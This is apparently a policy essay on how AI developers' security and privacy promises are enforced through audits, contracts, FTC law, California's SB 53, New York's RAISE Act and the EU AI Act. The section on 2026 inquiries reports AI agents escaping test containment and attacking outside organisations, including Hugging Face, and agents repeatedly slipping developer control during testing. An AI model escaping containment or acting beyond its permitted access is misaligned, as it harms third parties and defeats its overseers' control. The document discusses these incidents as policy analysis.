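*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. Unlike in a typical SOC 2 examination, the auditors would look at the whole organisation and have secure access to confidential information about its models and practices. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. It also considers alternatives to having the audited company pay.

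The higher levels would suit promises about model weights. An auditor could count the people with access, compare that number with the published policy, and try to copy a file without permission. But deep access makes the auditors insiders too, and a spy seeking the weights might find it easier to join the audit firm than the developer.

Too few people are both qualified and independent. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, argue that the state needs to strengthen the network of organisations that can assess developers' claims. The report's own contributors show how small the field is. Since working on the report, one author has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the state office that receives developers' incident reports.

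An earlier version of the California law would have required large developers to commission annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that they had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

### What a contract adds

A company can edit its web page whenever it likes, but changing a negotiated contract normally takes both parties' agreement. If a bank's contract states that no employee of the AI developer will read its prompts, that promise lasts until the bank agrees to change it or the contract ends. But many contracts incorporate the provider's online policies "as updated from time to time", so the provider can change any promise in those policies by editing the page. A careful customer attaches a dated copy of the policy to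 the contract and adds a clause saying that later versions can't reduce its protection.

A contract can also define terms that web pages leave undefined, such as whether "not stored" means that no copy exists anywhere or only that the provider has none. A clause on changes might require 90 days' notice of any new exception and let the customer leave with a refund. Such a clause would have required Anthropic to tell a customer directly when it reworded the grounds for human review in the summer of 2026.

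Audit rights matter most for promises that customers can't check from outside. European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another to allow audits, including inspections. Large providers usually offer their SOC 2 report instead and restrict visits, which is fair because inspections by thousands of customers would create a security risk. A customer may get more from narrower rights, such as regular copies of the access logs for its data, or permission to send in an independent expert after a suspected breach.

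If the provider breaks its promise, the customer can sue without proving that the provider meant to deceive anyone. But the customer normally has to prove a loss to recover damages, and an employee who reads a confidential memo may cause no loss that a court can measure. The contract can address this by setting in advance a reasonable sum payable for each breach.

Most providers also cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A law firm that pays $100,000 a year and loses a $2 million client because of a leak could then recover at most $100,000. Large customers often negotiate a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality. In Becker's terms, a higher cap increases L, while access to logs increases p. A customer that can get only one should probably choose the logs if it worries about misuse that would otherwise go unnoticed.

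Consumers can't negotiate any of this. They accept standard terms, which the company can often change by giving notice and which, in the United States, may require individual arbitration of disputes. Few people would go through arbitration because a contractor had read one of their chats, so consumers depend mostly on public agencies for enforcement.

### The American rule against deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove the company intended to deceive anyone. The rule covers access-control promises as well as technical guarantees, so the FTC could act against Uber for promising ongoing monitoring that it had let lapse.

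In January 2024, staff at the FTC applied this rule to companies that sell access to AI models. They warned that a developer has to keep its promises about customers' data wherever it makes them, including in advertisements and online marketplaces, and that this protects business customers too. They said a developer could also break the law by leaving out something important, and gave the example of a photo app whose maker said it used facial recognition only if users turned it on, without mentioning that this was true only in some places. They added that the agency had previously made companies delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. Losing a model could be a much larger penalty for an AI developer than a fine.

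A month later, FTC staff warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms so they could train AI on data they had already collected. The agency had used the same legal theory in 2004, when it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, with changing its privacy policy to share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company.

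By these standards, Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumers' chats by default carried fairly little legal risk, because the company announced the change and mostly didn't apply it to old conversations. The main risk is that the switch allowing training was already on, while the January warning called for "affirmative express consent". OpenAI faces more legal risk because it discloses on a help page that people may read chats, and the same warning criticised companies for burying disclosures behind hyperlinks.

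These were staff blog posts, not binding rules, and the agency's leadership has since changed. In March 2025 the agency removed four years of business guidance from its website, according to Common Dreams. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported that at least three posts about AI, written by staff under the previous chair, had also been removed. The two warnings from 2024 were apparently still online in mid-2026. Removing a post doesn't change the statute. The agency's plan for 2026 to 2030 also makes privacy and data security a separate enforcement priority, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

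The penalty is a bigger weakness. The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim, so the first broken promise costs the company little unless customers leave. Zoom, for example, paid nothing in its settlement. Fines can be large if the company later violates the order. In 2022, Twitter paid $150 million over allegations that it had violated its 2011 order by using phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising.

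Companies that sell shares must also avoid misleading investors. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company, partly over a statement on its website that allegedly exaggerated its access controls and password rules. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but allowed the claims about that statement to continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

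### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders and insiders. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

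Until 2026, a developer in California could abandon a voluntary policy at little legal risk, unless it had misled consumers or investors. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

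The law has large gaps. It addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a false claim about who reads customers' chats would normally fall outside it. As passed in 2025, it requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign government could therefore steal a company's best model, and the company would have no duty under this rule to tell the state.

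The gaps became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the incident. OpenAI had opposed the law, but the next month it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

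New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the Californian model. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law that covers frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

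### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models' weights with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer for giving it false or misleading information, so its questions are more likely than a researcher's to get truthful answers.

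| Law | Date | Maximum penalty | Enforcement against AI developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Already in force | Usually an order first, then more than $50,000 per violation of it | Investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others; no charges announced |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No penalty announced |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | None possible yet |
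| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |

A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a European fine of up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A single Californian fine would be less than the $3 million that the developer in the earlier example saves by closing its monitoring team, so it would not be enough to deter that developer even if discovery were certain.

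### The inquiries of 2026

Investigators in Washington, California and Brussels are examining AI developers, mainly because of agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. No court or regulator has yet decided whether either company broke the law or misled anyone.

On September 30, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, an agency spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena ran to about 50 pages and covered marketing materials, privacy policies, security incidents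 and safeguards. The agency can therefore compare the companies' public statements with their internal documents. On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

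Much of the complaint is about assurances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models in environments strong enough to contain them, which is close to a technical guarantee, and that it monitored them closely, which is a promise about internal controls. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

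*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. This doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately, though it may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively, but Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, a company can keep even a state investigator from learning much for several months.

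Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state's allegation, also untested, was that they had suppressed internal safety warnings and concealed ChatGPT's risks from users (Fortune, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents. Officials may argue that the companies did not properly assess the risks of their internal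 research. If that argument fails, the Commission's new powers will have much less effect on what developers do before they release a model.

### Employees who report

Investigators need a reason to start looking. The victim of the Hugging Face attack noticed it, but a reviewer who reads a stranger's conversation leaves no trace outside the company. Often only colleagues could report such misuse, as the Ring employee did when she told her supervisor about the engineer watching women.

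Suppose 50 employees know that their company has stopped monitoring access, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it to the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues share the same fear of losing their jobs, which legal protection is supposed to reduce.

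SB 53 prohibits large developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. Late amendments narrowed the protected group to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). This leaves out contractors, such as the people OpenAI hired to read ChatGPT conversations, and engineers on other teams who come across a problem.

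Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law to the government, and a deceptive privacy promise could be such a violation. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases, so someone who knows a company misled investors may have a financial reason to come forward. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it extends to contractors. These laws mostly protect reports to the authorities. An employee who takes documents to a journalist first has much less protection, though journalists have revealed several of the best-documented cases.

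### Would firms simply promise less?

If companies are penalized for breaking specific promises, their lawyers will advise them to make vaguer ones. For example, a developer might replace a promise to delete chats "within 30 days" with a promise to keep them "only as long as necessary", because a breach of the second promise would be very hard to prove.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had wanted to clarify it, as Fortune (2026) reported. No public ruling has settled who was right. The dispute shows how ambiguous wording can help a developer defend itself, and clarifying that wording could easily leave the framework requiring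 less than readers had thought.

Liability can't explain every retreat, because Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders in May 2025, before California passed SB 53. Vaguer wording is sometimes an improvement. Dropbox's customers were better off reading that employees were "prohibited" from accessing their files than that employees "aren't able to", because the first statement was true and let them make an informed decision about what to upload.

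The objection is stronger when a company replaces a specific true statement with an empty one. "We take security seriously" can hardly be false, and it gives a customer nothing to rely on or compare with a competitor's claim. Large customers can insist on exact terms in a contract, but consumers and the people a stolen model might harm can't.

Lawmakers can limit the problem by requiring companies to disclose particular facts. SB 53 partly does this, because a developer has to address a list of subjects and can't avoid liability by publishing nothing. California has yet to settle how detailed the answers must be, which is one of the choices Singer and colleagues say it has to make early. The state could ask for the number of people who can copy a model's weights, or a complete list of the reasons for which staff may read a conversation. A developer could still choose weak controls, but it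 would have to describe them accurately.
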